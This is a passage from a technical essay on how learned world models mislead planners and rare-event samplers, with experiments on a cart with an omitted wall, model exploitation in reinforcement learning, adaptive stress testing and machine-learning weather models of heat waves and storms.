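| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 17.77 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 17.77 | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 17.77 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 17.77 | 0.94 |

With the wall-free model, the planner drove the cart into the wall and kept it there in all 20 episodes at every wall position. The predicted reward lay just beyond the wall, so the planner made the same mistake at each step. It lost nearly all of the available return, although random actions often did no better. In a comparison of 100 episodes, it scored slightly above random actions in 86.

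The acceptance rates matched the law. In 300 repetitions of the 40-run test, the wall-free model passed 0.3% of the time with the wall at 4 and 67% with the wall at 8. Raising the tolerance from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3 made almost no difference because the model was exact away from the wall and badly wrong at it.

The other two systems gave similar results. One was a pendulum with a hard stop, which between 0.07% and 29% of random runs reached, depending on the stop's angle. When the planner's model omitted the stop, the pendulum ended up pressed against it in every episode, with a return of at most 1.23 instead of 20.08. In the third system, an object moved in a plane and froze if it touched either of two circular patches. A planner whose model omitted both patches got stuck at the edge of one and earned nothing, while a planner with the true model earned about 18 to 21. The chance of missing both patches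 depends on how often a run touches at least one of them. Multiplying the separate chances for each patch gave errors of up to 17%, because touching one patch changes the chance of touching the other.

Aguilar Martín then had two versions of GPT-5.4 write the programs from 40 recorded runs and a description that left out the wall. For all 20 distinct sets of cart runs without a wall contact, the resulting program omitted the wall, passed the test and left the planner stuck. Such data cannot distinguish a model without the wall from the correct one, so information about the wall would have to come from prior knowledge or the description.

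When the recorded runs included a contact with the wall or the pendulum's stop, the language models recovered the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. They did not recover the shape of a patch in any of 156 attempts, so including the rare event in the data is necessary but not always enough.

These programs had to match the same runs that the language model had learned from. Of the 650 programs that matched their original runs perfectly, 40 failed on a fresh set of 40 runs, and 39 of those failed only where the fresh runs touched a wall, stop or patch. A fresh test helps because it gives another chance to see the event. If the first 40 runs miss the wall and the language model therefore omits it, the program can pass the second test only if theаdditional 40 runs also miss the wall. The chance that all 80 runs miss it is (1 − r)^80, where r is the chance that a single run touches it.

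Aguilar Martín used planners rather than rare-event samplers, but the missing wall would also make a sampler's estimate of p wrong. If failure means hitting the wall under random actions, then p equals r, and the wall-free model gives m = 0. A sampler run in this model would correctly find no failures. If failure means passing a point beyond the wall, the model instead produces failures that the real wall prevents.

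The total variation distance between the true and modelled runs is only r, because they agree until the cart touches the wall. The relative entropy of the truth from the model is infinite, because the system produces runs that are impossible in the model. Yet the measured error on test data is zero until a test run includes a contact.

### Smooth errors and abrupt rules

An error this large could not be so localised if the system and the model were both smooth. Suppose neither function's output changes by more than L for each unit of change in its input. If they differ by η at some point, the difference falls by at most 2L per unit of distance. They therefore still differ by more than the tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

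(η − ε)/(2L).

For the cart, leaving out the wall causes an error of 4.2, and the tolerance is 0.01. Away from the wall, L is 1.27. With that L, an error of 4.2 at one point would keep the error above the tolerance for at least 1.65 units around it, in position, velocity and action. Confining the errors above the tolerance to a cube 0.1 units wide would require an L of at least 42. A rule that stops the cart at position 8 has no finite L, since an arbitrarily small change in position can change the outcome completely, so a program can be exact on one side of that boundary and completely wrong on the other.

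Aguilar Martín checked this by replacing the wall at position 4 with a smooth patch of extra drag. About 18% of random runs revealed the error in a model that left out the drag, compared with 14% for a model that left out the wall. The model without the drag failed all 300 acceptance tests.

But the theorem needs both functions to be smooth. A linear model fitted to runs without wall contacts passed the acceptance test, yet it predicted that the cart would go straight through the wall. The real cart's dynamics, unlike the model, were not smooth. When four of the 3,200 training steps included wall contacts, the linear model still did not reproduce the wall, but fitting those contacts introduced errors of up to 0.012 elsewhere, and the model failed the test. A neural network can also have a large L, which weakens the guarantee. The test can miss even a large region of error if its runs rarely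 go there.

Aguilar Martín calculated that, for smooth functions with L at most 5.77, 40 passing runs rule out with 95% confidence an error as large as the wall's in a region near the cart's starting point. But only 1.9% of the states and actions that the misled planner simulated lay in a box around the start that contains this region. Random actions mostly keep the cart near the start, while the planner searches far to the right, where the model predicts the larger reward.

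The damage also depends on how the planner searches. A second planner used the cross-entropy method, described earlier for importance sampling, to find good action sequences. On the cart, it earned the same return with and without the wall in its model. With the wall at 8, only 18 of the 1.28 million action sequences it simulated crossed the wall's position, compared with about 8% for the first planner. It avoided the error because its search rarely reached that region, and Aguilar Martín notes that such a limited search can also miss real rewards. A rare-event sampler seeks out rarely visited states, so it is less protected from errors there.

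## What does model-based reinforcement learning show?

The planner that drove a cart into a wall missing from its model is an example of model exploitation, in which an optimizer's gain in a learned model comes from the model's errors and disappears in the real system. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem for years because many of their methods search learned models. Only part of their evidence applies to tail probabilities, because a planner is not a rare-event sampler.

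In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a reward at each step. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return (the sum of the rewards over a run, often with later rewards discounted). A model-based method first fits a world model to records of the environment. It can then train a policy by repeatedly simulating runs in the model and adjusting the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. It can also use the model to make a new plan at each step, as the cart's planner did.

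### A controller trained in a model of Doom

The best-known early example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent had to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One neural network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict a probability distribution for the next compressed frame, along with the chance that the agent had died. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model and tested it in the real game.

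In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the model's internal memory as input, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

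They raised the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of each simulated frame, to make exploitation harder. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
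| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost the full time in the model but did slightly worse than random actions in the real game. Not all of this gap came from the search finding policies that exploited errors in the model. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the model missed nearly every failure and any policy would have scored close to the maximum. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller trained at that temperature achieved the best real score.

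The settings that helped to train a policy would be bad for estimating a probability. Extra randomness changes the distribution that a sampler is meant to measure. If a temperature of 1.15 multiplied the variance of our standard normal variable by 1.15, the probability of exceeding 5 would rise more than fivefold. The model's rule for death is also unsuitable. Because death is improbable at any one step, Ha and Schmidhuber counted it only when its predicted probability was above 50%, which they found more stable than sampling it from that probability. If the model predicted a 10% chance of death at each of ten steps, 65% of runs should end in death, but none would under this rule.

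### Short runs from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) limited how far a policy could follow the model's errors by starting each simulated run from a state recorded in the real environment and continuing it for only a few steps. They trained the policy on these runs, used it to collect new real data, and refitted the model.

Janner and colleagues first derived a lower bound on the real return, equal to the return in the model minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the model's error per step, with how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. A similar bound for short runs is highest when their length is zero, which, taken literally, means the model should not be used at all. They justified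 using it with measurements instead. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 to 15 steps during training, and single-step runs gave much of the same benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step runs, but training on them worked less well. Runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and Janner and colleagues concluded that a policy trained on short enough runs may not exploit the model at all. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them. The approach is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes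 training on roughly 5 to 20 simulated transitions for each real one, with the real ones limiting the effect of the model's bias.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give model exploitation a formal definition. Let T be a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

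J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real system and T′ the learned model, someone who trusts the model will prefer the worse of these two policies.

Their main result concerns sets that contain some policy together with every sufficiently small change to it. If two transition models rank the policies in such a set differently, and neither ranks them all as equal, then the models must order at least one pair of policies in opposite ways. They cannot differ only because one model ties two policies where the other ranks one higher. The result still holds if the set contains only policies with close to the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

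The proof compares the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest under each model. If the two directions differ at some policy, some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the original and changed policies form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies the same way, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. However, the policies in a reversed pair may differ very little in return, and the theorem does not imply that an optimizer will choose the wrong one.

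Reward hacking, in which an agent optimizes a flawed reward function, is defined in a parallel way, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is just as unavoidable on large policy sets. They also showed that on finite sets, under mild conditions, any reward function has a partner that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee does not extend to transition models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, one earns nothing, and the third earns the reward in one state only. Every transition model ranks these three in the same order, so no model has the differently ranking partner that the guarantee requires. The example therefore contains no exploitation, and the paper leaves open which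 finite policy sets are safe from exploitation.

The paper also asks when large reversals are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions, over all states and actions. No pair of policies is then reversed by more than ε under both models if the effective horizon is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

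The simpler condition 1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ) also suffices. It limits reversals to about 100δ when γ is 0.9 and 10,000δ when γ is 0.99. With δ = 0.001, these limits are 0.1 and 10, compared with maximum returns of 10 and 100.

This condition is very hard to meet for rare failures. Suppose a failure gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, there are no other rewards, and we want to compare two controllers with failure probabilities near 10⁻⁶. Ruling out reversals above 10⁻⁷ at an effective horizon of 10 requires δ to be below 10⁻⁹. Confirming this for a single state and action would take billions of test transitions. A bound designed for a single reward could relax the requirement about tenfold, which would not help much.

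A model can rank every policy correctly and still give the wrong failure probabilities. If it doubles the failure probability of every policy, the ranking stays the same, so the model is not exploitable in this sense. But a sampler's estimate for each policy would be twice the true value.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, argue that exploitation in practice concentrates where epistemic uncertainty is high. They corrected learned models of mazes with 1,600 judgements of which predicted moves were more realistic. The original models predicted 84–88% of moves correctly, depending on the maze's size. Judgements spread evenly over the maze raised this to 90–93%, and judgements focused on uncertain states raised it to 94–97%. This suggests that many of the errors were in uncertain states. However, the judgements came from a program that knew the true rules, and the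 experiment did not test whether a policy exploited the corrected models less.

### A case with little sign of exploitation

Spieler and Behnke (2026) report contrary evidence in *Dream-MPC*. Their planner takes five action sequences proposed by a policy, adjusts each to raise its predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best one. They checked for exploitation on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. Over 30 test episodes, the predicted and actual returns differed little. The version they tested planned 15 steps ahead without an uncertainty penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the agreement. Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon is probably the reason, and that replanning at each step may also help compensate for the model's errors.

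The average return in this version was only 147 out of a possible 1,000, with a standard deviation of 101. The planner had found neither a false route to a high score nor a real one. Spieler and Behnke also warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. They examined an existing planning method on a harder task, a simulated running dog. Its value estimates, which predict the return beyond the planning horizon, were too high early in training and too low at the end. Thirty episodes also provide little evidence about rare events, since an event with probability one in a thousand would have a 97% chance of not occurring in any of them.

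### How a planner differs from a sampler

A sampler weights states by their probability under the model, whereas a planner ignores how improbable a state is. False failures to which the model assigns extremely low probability therefore barely affect the sampler's estimate. But if the model makes a false failure region a thousand times too probable, that region's contribution to the estimate is also a thousand times too large.

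A planner chooses the agent's actions, while a sampler chooses the random disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise. A planner's new policy can spend all its time in states that the old policy never reached. When a sampler tests a fixed controller in a model fitted to that controller's own records, most simulated runs stay in states the data cover well, and only the tail is thinly covered. An engineer who tests new driving software in a model fitted to the old software's records loses this advantage, because ordinary runs, as well as rare ones, can reach states with little or no data.

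The difference in how they treat probability matters less as failures become rarer, because rarer failures cluster more tightly around the most likely one. A standard normal variable that exceeds 2 has a mean of 2.37, which is 19% above the threshold. For a threshold of 5 the mean is 5.19, less than 4% above, and for a threshold of 10 it is about 1% above. An ideal sampler therefore takes most of its draws near the point that a search for the most likely failure would find.

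The table shows how this affects the estimate for a rescaled version of the earlier pocket model and for a second version in which the pocket is farther out than the real failures.

| Real failures lie above | Nearer false pocket | Share of failures that are false | Farther false pocket | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.5 to −2.25 | 49% | −3 to −2.75 | 21% |
| 5 | −5 to −4.5 | 92% | −6 to −5.5 | 6% |
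| 10 | −10 to −9 | 99.99% | −12 to −11 | 0.003% |

As failures become rarer, the false pocket comes to dominate the estimate if it contains the most likely failure, and its contribution vanishes if the most likely failure is real. So for very rare failures, the accuracy of the estimate depends largely on whether the model is right about its most likely failure. A planner rewarded only for reaching a failure could end up in the false pocket or the real one.

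### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches directly for the most likely failure, which places it between planning and sampling. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning agent that controls the disturbances while the system under test responds to them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that the standard reward is usually zero for a failure, and that a run that ends without one receives a penalty equal to its distance from failure. The reward also favours likely disturbances. If it does so by adding the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, these terms sum to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, and the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one.

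Lee and colleagues include likelihood because failures can almost always be reached if the environment may do anything, such as having an oncoming car swerve into our lane at the last moment. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. The method is still used. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), the agent steers several ships toward a vessel with a collision-avoidance system, and the reward discourages abrupt changes of course.

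Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances and takes their probabilities into account, as a sampler does, but it looks for a single best run, like a planner, and does not estimate the total probability of failure. For the nearer pocket in the table, a perfect search would return a false failure in every row, even where half the failures are real. An engineer could expose the error by replaying that one run in a trusted simulator.

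The most likely failure may also differ from typical failures. Suppose X is the combined effect of 25 independent gusts, scaled so that X is still standard normal. In the most likely run that reaches 5, every gust is exactly one standard deviation in the same direction. In a typical failing run, the gusts average about one standard deviation but vary almost as much as usual. A model could therefore predict the steady run correctly and still be wrong about most failing runs.

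Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the search itself can also go wrong, because an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. They used Go-Explore, which saves promising states and restarts from them, much as splitting does. It found failures in a simulated pedestrian crossing that other reinforcement learning methods missed, without using the distance between car and pedestrian as a guide.

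### What carries over to tail estimates

The experiments with learned games and missing walls show that a search can reach states the model predicts poorly and return the model's errors as if they were discoveries. This supports one part of the argument about samplers, but it does not show how large the error in a tail probability will be. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller scored 2,086 in the model and 193 in the game, but this gap depends on a policy that could choose its actions and a model that had almost stopped producing fireballs.

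The encouraging results are also hard to apply to samplers. Short runs worked because they started from real states, but the data contain few real states close to a rare failure. If a failure takes 200 steps to develop from an ordinary state, 15-step runs started there will not reach it. Replanning works because the planner can correct its plan using the real outcome of each action, but a run simulated entirely in the model has no real outcomes to correct it.

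An agent that acts in the real environment also gets feedback on its mistakes. If it exploits the model, its real score falls short of the prediction, and the new data can correct the model. Feedback on an estimated failure probability comes very slowly. If a sampler estimates 10⁻⁵ and the true value is 10⁻⁶, rejecting the estimate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 real runs without a failure.

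## What have learned weather models shown about extremes?

Weather models provide more direct evidence about tail probabilities than learned games or robot tasks. Researchers can train a model on the output of a conventional climate model, run both many thousands of times, and compare how often each produces an extreme. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) did this for heat waves in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*.

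### An emulator compared with its own climate model

Their trusted simulator was PlaSim, a simplified global climate model. It solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a coarse grid and takes little enough computation to run 50,000 times. They trained a neural network emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead.

They measured heat waves by the average temperature from 1 August to 7 August in two regions, centred on France and the US Midwest. For each region, every run started on 2 July from the same atmospheric state, apart from tiny perturbations that grow until the runs differ completely. The runs for France started from the state that had led to the hottest such week in the training data, and those for the Midwest started from a random state. Each run counts as one summer, so a temperature that one run in 1,000 exceeds has a return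 period of 1,000 years. These return periods apply only to summers that begin in the chosen state.

In 50,000 emulator runs, both the average temperature and its variability were wrong. The return periods were inaccurate even for heat waves expected every few decades. In France, the emulator gave the right temperature for a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because its curve of temperature against return period happened to cross PlaSim's at that point.

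A match like this can easily occur by chance. Suppose the true temperature is a standard normal variable, and a model makes its mean 0.66 too low and its standard deviation 20% too high. The model then gives the correct once-in-2,000-years temperature. But its return period is 19 years for a temperature that truly occurs once in 10 years, and 28,000 years for one that truly occurs once in 50,000 years. The emulator's errors may have had the opposite signs, but a check at 2,000 years alone would have missed them either way.

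The emulator simulated weeks much hotter than the training maxima of 33.0 °C in France and 44.3 °C in the Midwest, but with the wrong frequency. A shortage of extreme training data is unlikely to be the only reason, since the errors began at return periods of decades. Each simulated summer required about 150 successive predictions, so small errors could build up. The emulator also had no information about soil moisture, which affects summer heat and which PlaSim does simulate.

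This part of the experiment used plain sampling, so it shows that the emulator's tail was wrong, but not that a rare-event sampler would steer toward the emulator's errors. A sampler that worked correctly inside the emulator would have reached the same wrong return periods with fewer runs.

### The same emulator as a guide

Lancelin and colleagues then ran 400 simulations in PlaSim and used the emulator only to guide splitting, in which some simulations are copied and others dropped. Ten and five days before the target week, and again on its first day, they made 100 emulator forecasts from each simulation's current state. Each simulation's score was the average temperature its forecasts gave for the target week. The algorithm weighted the simulations to correct for the copying and dropping. Because PlaSim generated every run, errors in the emulator's forecasts could make the estimate noisier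 but did not bias it.

| Method | Number of runs | Return periods |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling in PlaSim | 50,000 | Reference |
| Plain sampling in PlaSim | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Plain sampling in the emulator | 50,000 | Wrong even for events every few decades |
| Splitting in PlaSim, guided by the current temperature | 400 | Heat levels off beyond about 100 years |
| Splitting in PlaSim, guided by the emulator | 400 | Accurate up to 50,000 years |

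The result for emulator-guided splitting is the median of ten repetitions. The current temperature is the usual score function in climate studies, and it works well for averages over a whole season. But it predicts week-long heat waves poorly, so splitting with this score missed many of the runs that would have become extreme. The resulting curve falsely suggests an upper limit on heat. This error came from the sampler, since the simulator was PlaSim itself.

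At a return period of 10,000 years, emulator-guided splitting produced more than 100 times as many extreme heat waves as plain sampling with the same number of PlaSim runs. For the Midwest, it also reduced the number of runs needed for a given variance by a factor of more than 100. For France, the reduction in runs peaked at a factor of 25, at a return period of about 2,500 years, and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think this decline is mostly sampling error, because they estimated the variance from only ten repetitions. They suspect the reduction was smaller overall for France because the emulator forecast French heat waves less well without soil moisture.

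These speed-ups leave out the time spent running the emulator. Each 37-day PlaSim run required 100 forecasts each of 17, 12 and 7 days, or 3,600 emulated days in all. The emulator on one graphics processor was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim on 64 processor cores, so the forecasts would take about ten times as long as the simulations they guide, and a speed-up of 100 would shrink to about 9. Leaving out the emulator's time is more reasonable for a slower climate model. If the emulator were 10,000 times faster than the model, the forecasts would add only about 1% to the computing time.

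The experiment compares everything with PlaSim, so it leaves open how well PlaSim itself reproduces the frequency of real heat waves.

### Optimizing the start of a forecast

Other researchers have searched learned weather models directly for extremes, which Lancelin and colleagues did not do with the emulator. These models make it easy to calculate how changing each number in the starting state would change the forecast. A search can then adjust the starting state in many small steps until the forecast has a desired property.

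In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026), Vonich and Hakim used this method to make forecasts more accurate. They ran GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, from starting states in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state to make the forecast match the actual weather of the next 14 days as closely as possible. This reduced the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. The adjustments were no larger than the typical errors in such reconstructions.

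Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different architecture, because adjustments that only corrected errors in ERA5 should also help other models. Pangu-Weather's average error reduction peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse.

Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast, but the gap is not an exact measure of model exploitation. Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two successive states that GraphCast takes as input, and it does not use vertical wind speed. It also has a finer grid, so the adjusted states had to be interpolated. Some of the adjustments may also be real corrections. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation that carries air from the equator toward the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

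In an earlier study of one heat wave, Vonich and Hakim found similar improvements in the two models and took this as a sign that model error was not critical. The larger sample of 732 cases did not support that conclusion.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, let the search change GraphCast itself as well as the starting state for 36 start dates in 2017. Changing only the model reduced the forecast error over ten days by 76%, and changing only the starting state reduced it by 79%. A close match to the observed weather therefore could not show whether the model or the starting state had been wrong.

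They then added Pangu-Weather as a check. The search kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, the search rejected it and adjusted GraphCast instead. The table shows how much the adjusted starting states, with GraphCast unchanged, reduced the error in a standard measure of large-scale air flow over ten days.

| Rule for changing the starting state | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
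|---|---|---|
| It must help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| It must help both models | 31% | 21% |

The second rule narrowed the gap between the models from 64 to 10 percentage points. But Pangu-Weather was no longer an independent test, because the search had selected changes by their effect on its forecasts for the same dates. The check could also miss errors that both models share, and both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim say a stronger test would need independent observations and more models.

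The follow-up also made them less confident in their earlier argument that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days or more. When they allowed a separate correction to GraphCast for each forecast day, the error fell by 87%, and they could not tell how much of that drop was real correction and how much was overfitting.

Both studies targeted a known sequence of weather rather than an extreme. They are evidence that an optimizer can exploit the details of one weather model, but they do not measure the error in any tail probability.

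### Searching for worse heat waves and storms

The same method can be used to search for extremes. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) applied it to the heat wave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. They adjusted the model's initial state, eight days before the peak, to raise the average temperature over five days, and penalized large adjustments.

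After 75 steps, the search found a heat wave 3.7 °C hotter than the hottest run in an ensemble of 75 runs with random variations. The hottest of 75 random runs is typically about a one-in-a-hundred event, so exceeding it does not by itself show that a heat wave is very rare. The search also does not estimate how improbable its result is.

Some features of the result are reassuring. The search strengthened the large atmospheric waves that accompany real heat waves, while wind, humidity and surface pressure stayed within the ensemble's range. A second search on a finer grid also exceeded its ensemble. Whittaker and Di Luca expect the 3.7 °C figure to be an underestimate because NeuralGCM leaves out the extra heating from dry soil. But dry soil is a known weakness of the model, and an optimizer can also find unknown ones. They recommend running the adjusted starting states in a conventional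 weather model, which their paper does not do.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM to turn ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. Their main example was Fiona, a 2022 hurricane that moved north toward Canada. Their search changed the weather two days earlier so that Fiona merged with a trough of low pressure off the US coast. The storm's central pressure fell to 919 hPa, making it stronger than in the original forecast (976 hPa) and stronger than Sandy (940 hPa).

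The result depended heavily on the penalty for changing the starting state. With no penalty, the pressure fell to 896 hPa. With a penalty five times the standard strength, it fell only to 940 hPa, and with ten times the standard strength, only to 950 hPa. The user chooses the penalty's strength, so 919 hPa is not an estimate of the worst possible storm.

Hakim and Agrawal needed a second penalty, on rapid changes during the first hour of the forecast. Without it, the search filled the starting state with noise that died away almost immediately. Learned weather models quickly remove small-scale noise, so it hardly affects the later forecast, and optimizing only the forecast does little to keep it out of the starting state. Vonich and Hakim added a related penalty in their follow-up study for this reason.

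When Hakim and Agrawal ran the same starting state in finer versions of NeuralGCM, the storm was slightly weaker, at 927 and then 929 hPa. This is a useful check because each version's neural network was trained separately. However, all the versions use the same type of model, and the search ran on a grid too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. On that grid, the original forecast for Fiona began at about 985–990 hPa, while the real storm was at 930–935 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal leave tests in high-resolution conventional models to future work.

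They also ran 1,000 forecasts from randomly perturbed starting states, and none came close to the 919 hPa storm. At 95% confidence, the storm's probability under those perturbations is at most about 0.3%, but it could be far lower. To estimate the probability, a rare-event sampler would have to weight each starting state by how likely it is, instead of using a penalty of arbitrary strength. Whittaker and Di Luca suggest searching for the typical way an extreme develops, which would be a step in this direction.

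### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Researchers disagree about whether learned models can predict weather beyond the extremes in their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models underestimated how often temperatures and winds broke local records, and by how much. Their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin, which Zhang and colleagues interpreted as a structural limit on extrapolation. Sun and colleagues (2025) had raised similar concerns about severe tropical cyclones.

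The models that Zhang and colleagues compared were deterministic, giving a single forecast for each starting state. Newer learned models are probabilistic and generate a range of possible forecasts. Three 2026 studies compared such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which makes 50 forecasts from slightly different starts.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned models on heat over land in 2022. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. Forecasts were scored by the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The learned models reduced this error by 21% and 24% three days ahead. Across forecasts of up to five days, 39–45% of records were hotter than every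 member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ones. The learned models' average forecast probability of a record was within about 6% of the observed frequency.

Statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share of completely missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned models, but its probability forecasts were still less accurate than those of the learned models. The learned models' advantage over the uncorrected ensemble therefore came partly from correctable biases in the ensemble.

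Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned models on thresholds increasingly far beyond the local record. In two-day heat forecasts, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on a score that combines the probability and severity of records. Their advantage was 18–34% at the record and 55–62% at two standard deviations (of the monthly maximum across years) beyond it. The advantage shrank for longer forecasts, and the results for wind were mixed.

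A better score did not always mean that the probabilities were right. Two of the learned models predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two about two-thirds as often. The physics-based ensemble predicted it eight times too often. These ratios are uncertain because only 28 cases reached this threshold, and some may belong to the same heat wave. Most of the improvement in the learned models' scores came from giving less probability to extremes that did not happen. For equally extreme winds ten days ahead, two learned models gave probabilities five and seven times too high.

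The third study, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), covered tropical cyclones. The best learned model gave better probability forecasts of a storm's position than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms evaluated in 2025, but it made the peak winds too weak. Even after further training on a more detailed data set, the learned models' wind speeds remained close to those in ERA5, which itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Sampling such a model for destructive winds would therefore underestimate their probability, however well the model predicted the storms' paths.

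### Disagreement about the reference

Even the reference data are uncertain in the tail. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses (the estimates of current weather used to start its forecasts). Only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when judged against the operational analyses, but results against ERA5 were mixed. The learned models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

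Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same problem when they re-examined deterministic forecasts for 2020. On days with record temperatures, the learned models had smaller errors than the physics-based forecast when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analyses. The physics-based forecast was better on the intensity of record winds under both references. The choice of reference may therefore explain part of the temperature dispute, but not the learned models' weakness in forecasting record winds.

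### Why selecting extremes makes good forecasts look bad

Another part of the dispute comes from judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme. Training on squared error pushes a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. An extreme outcome is usually well above that average, so even a perfect forecast of the average looks too low on those days.

Suppose temperature is a standard normal variable, and the best possible average forecast explains 80% of its variance. On days when the temperature is 3, the forecast averages 2.4, which is 0.6 too low. On days when the temperature is 5, the forecast averages 4, which is 1 too low. The underestimate grows with the extreme, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues, even though this forecast has no extrapolation error. But on days when the forecast is 3, the temperature also averages 3.

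The physics-based forecast in that comparison was a single simulated outcome rather than an average, so it had a better chance of reaching extreme values. Wessel and colleagues therefore consider the comparison unfair. Like Van Velthoven and colleagues, they recommend scoring probability forecasts on all days, including those when no record was broken. This counts false alarms as well as missed extremes.

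Deterministic models are still unreliable for estimating tail probabilities, despite the selection effect. Their predictions are averages, which vary less than outcomes, so sampling them makes extremes too rare, as in the earlier example of a model with too small a standard deviation.

The selection effect also does not prove that learned models can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that any such limits do not currently make learned models worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. A local record may also resemble training data from elsewhere in the world, so forecasting it may not require extrapolation. To test extrapolation more directly, Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them.

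### From forecasts to long-run frequencies

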